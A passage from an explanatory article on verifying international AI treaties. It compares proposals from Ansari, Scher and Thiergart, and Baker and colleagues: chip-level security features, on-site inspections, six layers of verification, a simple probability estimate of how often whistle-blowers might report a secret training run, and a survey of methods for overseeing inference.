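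A deeper disagreement is over how much access governments will allow. According to Ansari, treaties need the most advanced hardware, which is still years away. Ansari cites a timetable in which secure meters become widespread only five and a half to eight years after work begins. Scher and Thiergart also expect most of the technical methods to need years of research. But they think countries could verify many agreements even at short notice, because inspectors with enough access can do without much of the technology. A team that can enter a data centre, count the chips and install cameras has less need for chips that report on themselves. Countries that refuse this access would have to wait for the hardware.

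Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, external sensors such as power meters, whistle-blower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. They expect determined states to find ways round the three technical layers until research has made substantial progress, but the three that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation.

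The formula used for random checks also gives a rough estimate of how much whistle-blowers might help. If 200 people know about a secret training run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With 20 people it is 18%. Real employees don't decide independently, and a government that picks loyal staff and threatens their families could make the chance far lower. Baker and colleagues accept that nobody knows how well whistle-blowing would work, since it depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved.

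Overseeing inference looks no easier. In a September 2026 survey of 20 methods for doing so, Ansari found that some commercial technology already existed for 15, but that none was adequate against a state that runs the models itself. These ratings are partly a matter of judgement. A second person who rated seven of the methods gave five the same rating and rated the other two one step more pessimistically.
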